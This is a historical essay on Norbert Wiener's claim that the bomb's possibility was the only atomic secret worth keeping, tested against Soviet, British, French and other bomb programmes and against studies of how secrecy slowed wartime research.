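# Norbert Wiener on the Atomic Secret and the Costs of Secrecy

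## What did Wiener argue about secrecy and the atomic bomb?

Norbert Wiener (1894–1964) was an American mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). During the Second World War he worked on a mathematical theory of prediction to help anti-aircraft gunners hit moving planes. After the war he founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener (1950) explained the new field to general readers and warned them about its social consequences. In the book's chapter on secrecy, he claims that the one secret about the atomic bomb that the United States might have kept was that a bomb could be built at all, and that the country gave this secret away.

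The United States built the bomb in the Manhattan Project, which the Army ran from 1942 with British and Canadian help. Its managers compartmentalised the work so that each person learned only what their own task required. According to *The Association of Manhattan District Scientists*, thousands of people worked under heavy security without knowing that they were making a new kind of weapon. American aircraft dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki on 6 and 9 August 1945. The Smyth Report, an official account of the project by the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth, reached the newspapers on 12 August. In the opening pages, which appear in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Smyth Report*, Smyth writes that citizens can decide national policy wisely only if they are well informed. But General Leslie Groves, the project's director, warns there that anyone who discloses or obtains further information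 without permission faces severe penalties under the Espionage Act.

Congress then made the secrecy permanent with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The act gave control of the bomb to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and classified nearly all information about atomic weapons and the material that explodes in them, which meant that only approved people could legally have it unless the Commission chose to release it. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb on 29 August 1949. Senator Joseph McCarthy began his hunt for communists in the American government a few months later, and in 1954 officials revoked the security clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the building of the first bombs.

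The quotations here come from chapter VII, *Communication, Secrecy, and Social Policy*, of the second edition of Wiener's book, which came out that year. The historian Steve Heims, introducing a 1989 reprint, describes the revision as a notable reorganisation that left several chapters essentially unchanged and lost some of the blunter political remarks. Chapter VII is still blunt. It opens with McCarthy, complains of "blind and excessive classification", and compares the mood of the country to that of Renaissance Venice, whose rulers ordered the murder of emigrant craftsmen to protect the city's trade secrets. Both editions appeared after the Soviet test, so when Wiener writes that other countries would need only a few years, he is explaining something that had already happened once.

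### From gold to ciphers

Wiener begins his argument about secrecy with the price of jewellery, which he uses to show that information makes a poor commodity. A good commodity, such as gold or electricity, keeps its value as it passes from hand to hand, and its pieces add up the way money does. Information doesn't behave this way, because a reader learns nothing from a second newspaper with the same story, and only independent pieces of information come close to adding up. An old brooch will always fetch the price of its gold, but the price of its workmanship depends on fashion and on who else is bidding. Similarly, the Renaissance painters who discovered geometric perspective could delight people with it, but later every commercial artist who drew trade calendars could use it too.

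He ties this to physics by arguing that the amount of information in a message is, apart from its sign and perhaps a constant factor, the same quantity as entropy, the physicist's measure of disorder. Since disorder tends to grow in a closed system, information tends to be lost. The connection is loose, because a military secret loses value when a rival learns it or learns something better, not through physical decay. The observation about fashion and calendars supports the argument without thermodynamics. Triclot (2006), in *Norbert Wiener's politics and the history of cybernetics*, describes many of Wiener's political arguments as "encoded" in the vocabulary of information, and points out that Wiener himself did not believe that mathematics could settle social questions.

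Wiener complains that the ordinary citizen imagines a nation can store scientific knowledge in libraries and laboratories as it stores weapons in arsenals. He argues that even weapons store badly, because a weapon's worth depends on the other weapons it has to meet. Rifles keep fairly well, tanks poorly, and battleships and submarines not at all. He concludes that information is "more a matter of process than of storage" and that the safest country is the one that goes on learning. "There is no Maginot Line of the brain," he writes, referring to the French border forts that the German army went around in 1940. In other words, a country cannot preserve a technological lead, the time between one party's achieving something and a rival's achieving the same, by holding on to what it already knows. This argument falls well short of showing that secrecy is useless, since something that loses value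 may still be worth guarding while it has some.

Wiener also compares science to codebreaking. A codebreaker needs enough text in one cipher for its patterns to repeat. Wiener thinks the scholars who deciphered the Rosetta Stone did finer work than most secret services, and that scientists do the greatest decoding of all because they decode nature, which anyone with a laboratory can study. A physicist can go "upstream" of the people and papers a spy relies on and find the same law by studying atoms. This is independent rediscovery, which means reaching a result through one's own research without access to the first discoverer's work. Wiener therefore considers a law of nature the last thing anyone should hope to protect by secrecy.

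Wiener also holds that nature's code is harder to break than any human one, and that perhaps nobody could devise a cipher as hard as the atomic nucleus. Until 1945 the difficulty of the science protected the bomb. Afterwards the United States had to rely on human integrity, which he considers a weaker guard. But the American success did not by itself make the science any easier for Soviet physicists, so Wiener needs to identify something that did.

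Wiener points to the value of knowing that a problem has a solution, even without knowing the solution. People who want to frustrate codebreakers mix meaningless strings of characters in with the real messages. A codebreaker who fails to decode such a string cannot tell whether she has missed the pattern or whether there is none. If she knows that the message is "not gibberish", she can treat each failure as her own mistake and try again. Wiener argues that scientists are in the same position, and that somebody who knows a problem has an answer approaches it with a different attitude and is already "some fifty per cent of his way toward that answer".

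Wiener doesn't say what his fifty per cent measures, and he gives no example or calculation to support it. It is a figure of speech. If it meant half the time, another country could have repeated in eighteen months what took the Americans about three years, and he doesn't suggest anything so quick. His own theory of information doesn't explain the figure either, since the answer to a yes-or-no question carries on average at most one bit, the information in a fair coin toss, and the design of a bomb takes a very great many bits. If knowing that a bomb is possible is valuable, it is because the knowledge affects decisions, such as whether a government pays for enormous factories or a physicist repeats an experiment that failed. Its value must therefore depend on how much the rival doubted beforehand, and a government that already believed a bomb was possible would learn little from Hiroshima.

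### The secret and the spiral

Wiener moves from the codebreaker to the atomic bomb. He argues that the bomb's possibility was the one secret that might have been kept, but it was given to the public and "all potential enemies" without the least inhibition. Talent and laboratories are so widespread that, once the world's scientists know a problem of such importance has an answer, its "quasi-independent realization" will take "merely a few years anywhere in the world". The realization is only "quasi-independent" because the rediscoverers do their own work but have been told that an answer exists.

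Wiener doesn't say how the government should have kept the secret. Keeping it would have meant giving up the bomb both as a weapon and as a deterrent, since either use would reveal that it existed. He also maintains that any scientific secret gets out in time, so when he says this one "might have been kept," he can only mean kept for longer.

Wiener addresses one objection, the American belief that national "know-how" would keep the country ahead. He replies that the project's leading scientists included the Dane Bohr, the Italian Fermi and the Hungarian Szilard. Fear of the Nazis had brought them together, he says, and it would take more than propaganda to hold such a group together through a long rearmament. This is a good answer to a boast about national talent, but it doesn't address the more serious version of the objection, that the skill of running the plants might be harder to acquire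 than the physics.

Wiener then argues that secrecy harms the side that imposes it. Two pieces of information are worth little until one person combines them, and compartmentalisation keeps them apart. His example is an equation that three wartime projects each had to work out separately. He compares scientists under such a regime to sentries who march to the end of their beat, present arms and march back. He thinks it is harder and more important to ensure that one's own side knows enough than to ensure that the enemy doesn't.

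Finally, Wiener argues that every scientific secret spreads, and that "in this game a decade is a long time". In the long run he sees "no distinction between arming ourselves and arming our enemies", because the other side sooner or later gets any new weapon. Defence against it takes a new discovery, which also spreads. Research also makes dangers arrive sooner. Wiener guesses that without the wartime rush, Americans would not have had to worry about protection from atomic radiation for another twenty years. He writes that the enemy may be Russia, but it is even more the Americans' own reflection "in a mirage".

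Wiener compares the predicament to that of a man who wants to invent both a universal solvent, which will dissolve any solid, and a universal container, which will hold any liquid. The man cannot succeed at both, because a universal solvent would dissolve any container. Wiener doesn't explain what the two inventions stand for, but just before this he describes how each side in a conflict tries to keep its own channels of communication open and block its opponent's. The solvent is presumably research that can uncover anything, and the container secrecy that nothing can penetrate, so a government that funds both is working against itself.

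Wiener's argument is logically sound, but it proves less than he wants. Hydrofluoric acid dissolves glass, but chemists can keep it in plastic bottles. A container only has to hold one particular liquid for as long as it matters. Wiener says much the same about ciphers a few pages earlier, where he requires only that a code last longer than the message is useful.

Wiener presents these claims as a single argument, but a reader can accept some and reject others. Even if knowing that the bomb is possible barely helps a rival, other countries might still build it within a few years, with the help of spies or because their physicists had believed in it all along. Even if secrecy could protect a lead for thirty years, it might still cripple the research of the country that kept it. And even if every rival catches up in the end, arming oneself is the same as arming the enemy only if the years in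 between don't matter, and a country can do a great deal in four years.

### An idea already in circulation

Physicists on the bomb project said before Wiener did, and before Hiroshima, that the great secret was that the bomb was possible. In June 1945 a committee of Chicago scientists under James Franck warned the government that an arms race would begin in earnest no later than "the morning after our first demonstration" that nuclear weapons existed, and that other nations might then need three or four years to catch up. The extract headed *atom bomb* includes the passage.

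That autumn, the Atomic Scientists of Chicago made the point in almost the same words Wiener later used. In a statement printed in Time, they said the greatest secret about the bomb had been "the fact that it was possible to develop it successfully". They expected other countries to have bombs in two to five years. At about the same time, President Truman told Congress that practically all scientists agreed the essential theory was already widely known. In November, 515 scientists at Harvard and Wiener's own MIT who had done war research called for international control and warned about the dangers of secrecy, as The Harvard Crimson's *Savants Seek International Atom Control* (1945) reported.

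Even the Army's censors took it for granted that the project's success was itself a clue. Smyth and Richard Tolman, the physicist who edited the report for Groves, agreed on rules for what it could contain. One rule allowed them to print what competent scientists could work out from existing knowledge and the knowledge that the project had succeeded.

The Chicago statement is more careful than Wiener's chapter in one respect. Besides the greatest secret, the scientists named a "most essential" one, the route that development had to follow, which they said the Smyth Report had revealed. A trained staff could take any of the routes in the report and work out the steps. Hiroshima showed that the bomb worked, and the Smyth Report, six days later, showed which methods had worked. Wiener writes only about the first. Because the two came so close together, nobody can tell from the speed of later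 bomb programmes how much it helped just to know that a bomb was possible.

Other scientists shared Wiener's political views on the bomb. According to Triclot, his position on the arms race was close to that of the Federation of American Scientists, which grew out of the Manhattan Project, and he played no very specific part in the movement. His contribution was to try to explain a claim that the Chicago scientists had only asserted, that the greatest secret was that the bomb was possible. He used his example of the codebreaker to suggest why such a small piece of knowledge should matter so much.

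### The refusal of 1947

Three years before the book, Wiener himself refused to share one of his wartime papers with a researcher working on guided missiles, a Boeing engineer according to Triclot. Wiener (1947) explained the refusal in *A Scientist Rebels*, an open letter in the January 1947 *Atlantic Monthly*. Scholars customarily share information with anyone who seriously asks for it, but Wiener wrote that Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown that giving information is "not a necessarily innocent act". He thought guided missiles could have no practical use except to kill foreign civilians indiscriminately. He also said he did not expect to publish any future work that might do damage "in the hands of irresponsible militarists".

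In the same letter, he condemned the military for restricting talk among scientists, sometimes between people on the same project, and predicted that the policy would lead to "the death of science" if it continued in peacetime. He admitted that he was now censoring himself and that people might find this arbitrary, but explained, "I will not accept a censorship in which I do not participate".

That reason holds up on the question of who should decide what to release. Wiener objected to military secrecy partly because he thought it made scientists irresponsible, since a person who sees only a fragment of the work cannot answer for what it does. A scientist who decides for himself what to release has to think about the consequences. There was also a precedent in 1939, when, as the historian Weart recounts, the first arguments over nuclear secrecy took place among physicists, with Leo Szilard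 at the center, before there was a Manhattan Project to impose it.

The rule allows more secrecy than Wiener wanted. Scientists did take part in atomic censorship. Physicists wrote and edited the Smyth Report, and another physicist, Robert Bacher, sat on the Atomic Energy Commission. A government could satisfy the rule by giving scientists seats on the right committees, and it might still keep as much secret as before. It might also keep less secret. *For an Informed Public* (Physics Today, 1950) reported that by July 1950 Bacher, who had left office, was publicly pleading for the release of certain atomic secrets. Wiener's own conduct also conflicts with the rule, because a colleague with a peaceful use for one of his unpublished papers would have had no part in the decision to withhold it.

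Worse, a reason about who decides does not make withholding research effective. If a foreign laboratory can make discoveries without the Army's documents, it can make them without Wiener's. He partly concedes this in the letter, where he says that the engineer could get the old paper with enough effort, so he can protest only "pro forma". He does not concede it about his future work, though the same doubt applies. James Fenwick, a writer for the American socialist paper *Labor Action*, saw the weakness within months. In *Pure Science*, Fenwick (1947) called the refusal honourable but of limited utility, and thought that Wiener's critics were less moral than he was but more logical.

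Wiener soon came to a similar view himself. In a passage of *Cybernetics* (1948) that appears in Radical Notes' *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, he writes that "we do not even have the choice of suppressing" the new techniques, and that suppression would only hand their development to the "most irresponsible and most venal" engineers. According to Triclot, Wiener at first thought he could destroy his work or keep it to himself, then decided that publicity was better because others would soon reach the same results with less concern for the consequences.

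The letter therefore conflicts with the chapter if Wiener meant it to stop missiles. It makes better sense as a refusal to take part, since a man can refuse to help bomb civilians without believing that his refusal will prevent the bombing. *Cybernetics* also suggests a way to refuse without secrecy, which is for scientists to limit their own work to fields far from war and exploitation, such as physiology and psychology. Scientists who never do military work have no military results to hide. Wiener did roughly this when he left computing, where most of the money came from the military, and worked on artificial limbs and other aids for disabled people.

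## Did secrecy keep the bomb from other countries?

Wiener claimed that the main secret of the bomb was that it could be built, and that other countries would need only a few years to build their own. Both claims can be checked against what happened after 1945. The second is easier to check because many Americans made their own forecasts with specific dates.

### Forecasts of a Soviet bomb

Only the Soviet Union had both the motive and the resources to follow soon. The historian Michael Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, traces the American guesses about when it would succeed. The main ones, together with the Franck committee's, were these:

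| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Forecast | Soviet bomb due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franck committee | June 1945 | Three or four years after the first demonstration | 1948–49 |
| Groves | September 1945 | Seven to ten years at a peacetime pace | 1952–55 |
| Groves | October 1945 | Five to twenty years | 1950–65 |
| Szilard | October 1945 | Perhaps six years | 1951 |
| Groves | November 1945 | Fifteen to twenty years, if done in complete secrecy | 1960–65 |
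| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | Five years | 1951 |
| Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) | September 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, probably mid-1953 | 1950–53 |

The Franck committee reasoned that Soviet physicists had understood fission, the splitting of the uranium nucleus, by 1940 and could repeat the American work however well the Army hid it. It also thought that so large a country was bound to have uranium. It recommended that the government either demonstrate the bomb openly or keep its existence secret for as long as possible, to gain a few more years. The second option was to keep the secret that Wiener says might have been kept, but the President's advisers rejected it within weeks.

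Many of the project's physicists had met their Soviet colleagues before the war and thought they were just as able. Bethe and Seitz considered each country's motives, scientists, industry, starting point and access to uranium, and applied their five-year estimate to France, China, Sweden, Switzerland and Argentina as well as Russia. Groves, who had built the Pentagon, thought industry was the hard part. He had a low opinion of Soviet engineers and didn't believe that an economy ruined by war could build the plants. He also knew, as few other forecasters did, that an organisation under his control held 97 per cent of the world's known uranium.

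The Soviet test came in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. The Franck committee's estimate was right. Szilard, Bethe and Seitz had expected the test about two years later than it came, and most of Groves's estimates were much further off. Gordin points out that the people with the most access to secrets tended to give the longest estimates. In 1948 Oppenheimer expected the Soviet Union to be without a bomb "for a long time to come", and Arthur Compton, who had run the project's Chicago laboratory, said he wouldn't be surprised if it took until 1970.

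Gordin argues that Groves was right about what held the Soviet programme up, namely the uranium shortage and the wrecked industry. But Groves left out Stalin, who could force an impoverished country to put the bomb before everything else. The physicists' estimate was better than the reasons they gave for it. None of these forecasts allowed for spies, although Groves knew more than anyone about Soviet spying on his project.

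### How the Soviet Union did it in four years

Soviet physicists thought before Hiroshima that a bomb might work. David Holloway, the leading historian of the Soviet programme, describes their early research in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview*. Between 1939 and 1941, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton studied the conditions for a chain reaction, in which each splitting atom sets off others. Building on a paper that Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist in England, had published openly, they calculated that a bomb would need kilograms of uranium, not tons. The German invasion stopped them from publishing this result. According to the University of Maryland Digital Archive, two Ukrainian physicists also proposed an atomic arsenal to their government while knowing nothing of the secret work in the West.

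Such people had little to learn from Hiroshima about whether a bomb was possible, but their government had much to learn. In October 1941 a spy in London obtained a British report which concluded that a bomb was feasible, but Moscow did not act on it. The German army was approaching the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap. Stalin approved a small project in September 1942. Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who would lead it, read the British report that autumn and judged the bomb much more feasible than he had thought. Yet as late as May 1945 he and Beria were asking for only about 400 more people for his laboratory.

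Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin made the bomb the state's first priority. "Ask for whatever you like," he told Kurchatov, according to Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), an article on Holloway's history of the programme. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on it, most of them in mining and construction. This supports Wiener's view that knowing a bomb is possible is valuable, though the knowledge affected a dictator's spending more than scientists' persistence. But Hiroshima showed Stalin both that a bomb could work and that his main rival had one. Holloway thinks it was the American monopoly that alarmed Stalin. He might have ordered the same crash programme for that reason alone.

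Spies gave the Soviet programme much more than the knowledge that a bomb was possible. The most important was Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist who came with the British mission to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. In June 1945 he handed over a detailed description of the bomb later dropped on Nagasaki. David Greenglass, a technician at Los Alamos, and Alan Nunn May, a physicist on the project in Canada, also passed on information. Historians identified another Los Alamos spy, Oscar Seborer, only in 2019 (*Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project*, The Moscow Times).

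Carnegie Quarterly gives 1951 or 1952 as the best estimate of when the Soviet Union would have had a bomb without spying, so by that estimate spying saved two or three years. A 1990s newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists mentions estimates of about two years. These are guesses, and the people involved disagreed about how much the spying helped. Kurchatov wrote in a secret wartime letter that espionage had let his team bypass "many very labor-intensive phases" of the work. Khariton, who ran the bomb laboratory, said decades later that Fuchs's information had not much reduced the number of experiments. Both may be right, since a team with a stolen design doesn't have to search for one but still has to test every part. But Khariton was speaking after Soviet physicists had learned, to their discomfort, how many of Kurchatov's seemingly brilliant intuitions had come from spies, so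 the wartime letter is probably more reliable.

The Smyth Report also helped the Soviet Union. In *Knowing Machines*, a collection of essays on the sociology of technology, MacKenzie writes that the report and Fuchs's material together gave the Soviet team the confidence to try fewer approaches in parallel than the Americans had. But the report contained little about the design Fuchs described, which the Soviet Union built first.

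The Soviet Union also took uranium and specialists from Germany. In 1945 Khariton and a colleague found a hundred tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town, which Kurchatov estimated saved a year on the first experimental reactor. In 1946 the Soviet Union found large deposits of ore in its zone of Germany. It also took about 200 German specialists. Even so, Kurchatov missed the first date he had promised for a bomb, 1947, in large part because of trouble producing plutonium, the bomb's explosive material. We can't simply add up the years that each kind of help saved, because a finished design is no use until there is plutonium for the bomb.

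The test of 1949 is therefore weak evidence for Wiener's prediction. He expected scientists who knew only that an answer existed to find it for themselves. Khariton and Kurchatov were developing their own design, but they were under pressure to be quick and chose to copy the American one. Their date shows how fast a determined state could build an atomic industry when it had a design to copy. The estimate of 1951 or 1952 is more relevant, though it rests on historians' judgement. It matches what Szilard, Bethe and Seitz expected, and six or seven years can generously be called "a few".

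The hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon, provides a cleaner test. In the summer of 1949 Soviet physicists recommended building one, but Beria did nothing until President Truman announced early the next year that the United States would. Stalin signed the orders within weeks. The Americans tested a device of the new kind in November 1952, but Soviet scientists failed to find out how powerful it was, and according to Holloway the test made little difference to their work. In the spring of 1954 they did detect the enormous American tests in the Pacific. They soon came up with an equivalent design and tested it in November 1955. Shortly before that test, Kurchatov, Khariton and others told the Soviet leadership that they didn't know whether the Americans had had the same idea, but thought so because of the size of the American explosions. Holloway takes this as a sign that the Soviet scientists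 had the idea themselves. Their position was very close to that of Wiener's codebreaker, who knows only that the message isn't gibberish. But this is one case, and these physicists were among the best in the world and had years of practice.

### Keeping the possibility secret

If Hiroshima revealed so much, earlier secrecy might have been very valuable. Szilard thought secrecy might be needed from the start. In February 1939 he wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose team in Paris was studying fission. If a splitting uranium atom released more than one neutron, those neutrons could split further atoms, and a bomb might follow. Szilard suggested that physicists might then have to withhold their results from publication. Enrico Fermi answered "Nuts!" when Szilard raised the idea with him in New York.

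Weart recounts that by early April Szilard and his friends had nonetheless won over leading physicists in Britain, a rival group in Washington and a doubtful Niels Bohr. Under their plan, authors would still send papers to the journals to establish who was first, but editors would delay printing them, and copies would go privately to laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark. Joliot refused. He disliked secrecy, doubted that everyone would comply, and had been misled by a press release that implied Americans had already published the main result. His team's estimate of the number of neutrons appeared on 22 April. It prompted physicists in Britain and Germany to approach their governments, and official research began in both countries. The strongest evidence for secrecy at that stage is that this one published number, which made a chain reaction look likely, helped to start the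 German programme that the Manhattan Project's founders feared.

Szilard had more success with secrecy in 1940. Fermi and a student, Herbert Anderson, had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. Graphite, a cheap form of carbon, could therefore serve as a reactor's moderator, the material that slows neutrons so that they split more atoms. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to withhold the result, but a senior colleague at Columbia University persuaded him to agree. Louis Turner, at Princeton, held back a paper that pointed the way to plutonium. That summer, without government involvement, the physicist Gregory Breit got journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them, and his committee stopped the sensitive ones.

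In January 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe measured neutron absorption in graphite and concluded that it was too high. The German programme turned to heavy water, which is rare, and never obtained enough. Weart thinks that if Fermi's figure had been published, the course of the war "might conceivably have been changed". Withholding the figure also misled the British, who continued to regard carbon as an unlikely choice.

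More recent research weakens the case. *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II* (2024), by Patrick Park and colleagues, disputes the usual story, which blames Bothe's experimental mistakes. According to a summary from the journal publisher EPJ, tests in January 1941 discouraged Fermi just as much as Bothe. The Americans went ahead with graphite because later that year they found an exceptionally pure raw material in Pennsylvania. Bothe's graphite really was useless because it contained too much boron, which absorbs neutrons. On this account, Fermi's figure would not have given Germany a working reactor. But it might have given Bothe the codebreaker's advantage, because he might have realized that the fault lay in his sample and not in carbon, and looked for a purer one.

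Even with pure graphite, Germany would have been far from a bomb. Its whole project employed perhaps a thousand people. When the armaments minister, Albert Speer, asked in 1942 what it needed, Werner Heisenberg requested a very small sum. Wellerstein (2013), in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?*, cautions that Germany's failure is not strong evidence that Allied secrecy worked, since the Germans may have learned something and not believed it. Withholding the graphite result took little effort and may have delayed Germany, but it is much less likely to have decided whether Germany got the bomb.

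Breit's committee also gave something away by keeping papers out of the journals. In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving in the army, looked through recent foreign journals and found that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared. According to Scientific Russia's profile of Flerov, he concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on nuclear weapons, and he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb. His letter may not have mattered much. Holloway attributes Stalin's order that September to intelligence reports, including some about German research, and to the advice of the physicist Abram Ioffe. But Flerov was right, and he had reached his conclusion without help from a spy. He could infer from the missing articles that capable people thought a bomb worth hiding, though not that it would work. To prevent even that inference, the Americans would have had to keep publishing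 harmless papers on fission.

### Anywhere in the world?

Britain is the obvious example in Wiener's favour after the Soviet Union. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 ended its partnership with the United States, but the act did not preserve the American lead for long. Britain began its own programme in 1947 and tested a bomb in 1952. This was hardly independent rediscovery, though, because more than twenty British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, and some of them wrote a manual from memory.

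France is a better example. French scientists in the wartime project had worked on materials, not weapons, and MacKenzie finds no evidence that France copied anyone's design. It set up its weapons programme in 1955 and tested a bomb in 1960. Many people in France had assumed that only a superpower could build a bomb, until the British test undermined that belief. Hiroshima had shown that a bomb was possible, but the British test was more useful to France because it showed what a medium-sized country could do. China took about nine years and tested its bomb in 1964. It had Soviet help with training and equipment, but apparently not a design as detailed as the one Fuchs had provided.

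In 1964, the Livermore weapons laboratory in California began the Nth Country Experiment by asking two young physicists with new doctorates to design a "credible" nuclear weapon from published sources alone (National Security Archive, 2025, from declassified documents). A third joined in 1965, and one of the first two later left. They could use the laboratory's computers, but they could communicate with their supervisors about the project only in writing, so that no one's facial expressions would give them a hint. After about three years of part-time work, they had a design that experts judged would have exploded with a force of the same order as the Hiroshima bomb. *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes the result as an official finding that essentially no secrets were left in designing such weapons.

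The physicists named two advantages they had over Los Alamos. They knew a bomb could be built, and they had the large technical literature published since 1945. The experiment can't separate their effects. The physicists were also in the top quarter of American physics doctorates, and they never had to build anything. The project estimated that producing the plutonium would account for most of the cost of a real weapon.

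Wiener's argument is weak on the practical work of making a bomb, because he dismissed American know-how as a boast. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that designing a bomb depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and can't easily write down. Oppenheimer guessed in 1942 that about six physicists could solve the theoretical problems of the design. Three years later Los Alamos had a technical staff of around 3,000, many of them working on engineering that the physicists had thought trivial. Khariton asked for 70 people for his laboratory and needed many times that number. The British, with their manual, planned for fewer than 400 staff in atomic research and had more than 5,000 by 1952. Pakistan reportedly received a proven Chinese design and still needed several years to make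 part of it work.

No country has built a bomb faster than the Manhattan Project did. If knowing that a bomb was possible had saved later countries half the work, at least one of them should have been faster. The comparison is a little unfair, because none of them had America's wealth, but it suggests that the knowledge saved less work than Wiener thought.

Some evidence also counts against MacKenzie and Spinardi. Livermore's first two tests, in 1953, failed even though its designers could read all of Los Alamos's secrets, but they were trying unusual designs. As MacKenzie admits, every new nuclear state that had tested a bomb by the mid-1990s seems to have succeeded at its first attempt, which weakens the view that a newcomer needs skills it can learn only from an experienced team. North Korea's first test, in 2006, fits that view better because the explosion was far weaker than planned.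 In a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, MacKenzie and Spinardi also accept that people prepared to take short cuts might build a crude device fairly quickly. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 article in a CIA journal, Dennis makes a more modest claim that fits the record better: a lack of skill makes a programme slower and more expensive but doesn't stop it.

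In 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be fifteen or twenty nuclear powers by the 1970s. More than eighty years after Hiroshima there are nine. That is fewer than Wiener's "anywhere in the world" might suggest, but he was writing about what countries could do, and many that could build a bomb have decided against it. Of the six countries that Bethe and Seitz considered, the Soviet Union, France and China built one. Sweden did serious research towards a bomb but gave it up in the 1960s, and Switzerland and Argentina never built one. South Africa made a few bombs and then dismantled them. Germany and Japan have had the industry and scientists to build one for decades but haven't done so. These countries had treaties, allies and costs to consider, and American secrecy about bomb design had little to do with their decisions.

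Iraq and Libya are the real counterexamples, since both wanted a bomb and failed to get one. Iraq bought equipment abroad but had still not made enough material for a single weapon when it lost the Gulf War in 1991. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan offered Libya a complete production system, but Dennis doubts that anyone there could have used it. Both countries had access to the idea behind the bomb, which by then was in any good library. They lacked the skill to build one, which a patient government could acquire.

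The most lasting barrier has been getting the materials, and that barrier didn't depend on secrecy. Groves delayed the Soviet programme by controlling uranium ore, until Soviet prospectors found their own. Since then, governments trying to stop the spread of the bomb have concentrated on the plants that turn ore into explosive material. They can restrict the sale of equipment, inspect the plants or bomb them, as Israel did to an Iraqi reactor in 1981. They can do this even when a country's physicists already know how a bomb works.

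## Does secrecy slow the science of those who keep it?

Even a secret that never leaks can do more harm than good if it slows down the people who keep it. Wiener thought this had happened to him. During the war, a type of equation that he had helped to solve turned up in his own project and in at least two unrelated ones. It was an integral equation, in which the unknown is a function that appears inside an integral. In *Communication, Secrecy, and Social Policy*, he recalls that he knew the equation was bound to arise in one of the other projects, and that a little consultation would have told him it also arose in the third. But the projects were in different places and had different levels of secrecy, so nobody could pass the result from one to another.

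Wiener puts the delay at six months to a year, "and probably considerably more", on top of many man-years of expensive work. He thinks an enemy would have had to make very good use of the result to do as much damage. One project had a problem and another had the answer, and neither was worth much until the same person knew both. A mathematician stuck on the equation also didn't know that anyone had solved it. By Wiener's argument about codebreakers, that knowledge is what would help an enemy most, and secrecy had kept it from his own side.

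Wiener's story is one participant's recollection, and he was the expert nobody had consulted. He doesn't name the projects or any weapon that arrived late as a result. Scientists also duplicate each other's work when they are free to talk. His story is good evidence that compartmentalizing research can waste time, but not of how much time it usually wastes.

### Compartments in the Manhattan Project

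The Manhattan Project looks like a counterexample to the claim that secrecy slows science, since it was compartmentalised and still produced a bomb in about three years. Groves later called compartmentalisation the heart of security, and claimed that it also made the work more efficient because people stuck to their own jobs. Szilard told Congress in 1945 that compartmentalisation had delayed the project by eighteen months. He said the relevant facts were in different compartments, so scientists were slow to realise that they could make enough of the explosive form of uranium. Neither man could prove his case, because there was no equivalent project without compartments to compare it with. Groves was also defending his own system, and Szilard had quarrelled with him for most of the war.

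The rule was also weakest at Los Alamos, where the design work was hardest. Oppenheimer held a weekly colloquium there where scientists from different divisions could discuss the whole problem. Groves considered it a security risk but tolerated it. He was stricter about contact with other sites, and Edward Condon, Oppenheimer's deputy, resigned within weeks in 1943, largely over the security policy. *How nuclear information has been hidden* (Harris, 2021), a review of a book by Wellerstein, reports that Bohr and Oppenheimer thought the secrecy contrary to scientific ideals. Edward Teller, who later championed the hydrogen bomb, objected because he felt it held back weapons development. So the speed of the project is poor evidence that compartments are harmless, though the open discussion at Los Alamos also made it easier for Fuchs to spy.

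Richard Feynman, a young physicist at Los Alamos, described two cases of harm from secrecy in a lecture thirty years later. The first was at Oak Ridge, the Tennessee plant that separated the explosive form of uranium. Most workers there did not know what they were handling, and even their superiors knew little about how a bomb worked. Emilio Segrè, a visiting physicist, saw men moving a container of uranium solution and learned that they planned to handle the purified material the same way. The Army thought this was safe because the plant would never hold enough uranium for a bomb. But water slows neutrons, so a much smaller amount in solution can start a chain reaction and kill the people nearby with radiation. Feynman went to Oak Ridge and, on Oppenheimer's advice, told the officers that Los Alamos could not take responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff knew how it worked.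 They let him explain, and the engineers changed their plans.

Feynman's other case was a group of young soldiers who ran calculating machines at Los Alamos without knowing what the calculations were for. Once Oppenheimer got permission to tell them, they began to invent better methods and to work at night without supervision. Feynman said that the group had taken nine months to solve three problems before they were told, and then solved nine in three months. That is a ninefold improvement, but some of it came from running several problems through the machines at once, and Feynman may have exaggerated. Still, the soldiers worked better because they knew the purpose of their work, not because they learned a fact that some other team had. Wiener's equation doesn't illustrate this benefit of openness.

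### Studies of patents and journals

Economists have measured some of the harm secrecy does, but they can rarely observe secret projects directly, so they mostly estimate what people outside those projects failed to invent.

From July 1940 the US Patent Office could order inventors to keep their applications secret. It issued more than 11,000 such orders during the war, on inventions from radar to synthetic rubber, and lifted nearly all of them at the end of November 1945. An invention filed in 1940 could therefore stay secret for five years, but one filed in 1945 for only a few months. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) used this difference to study the effect of secrecy, comparing how often later patents cited secret patents and others of the same class and year. Among inventors outside the government's war research programme, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly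 15 per cent more likely to receive any citation than those filed in 1940. Most of the difference came from citing inventions filed three or four years later, which suggests that a generation of follow-on work was never done, but that the ideas were not permanently lost.
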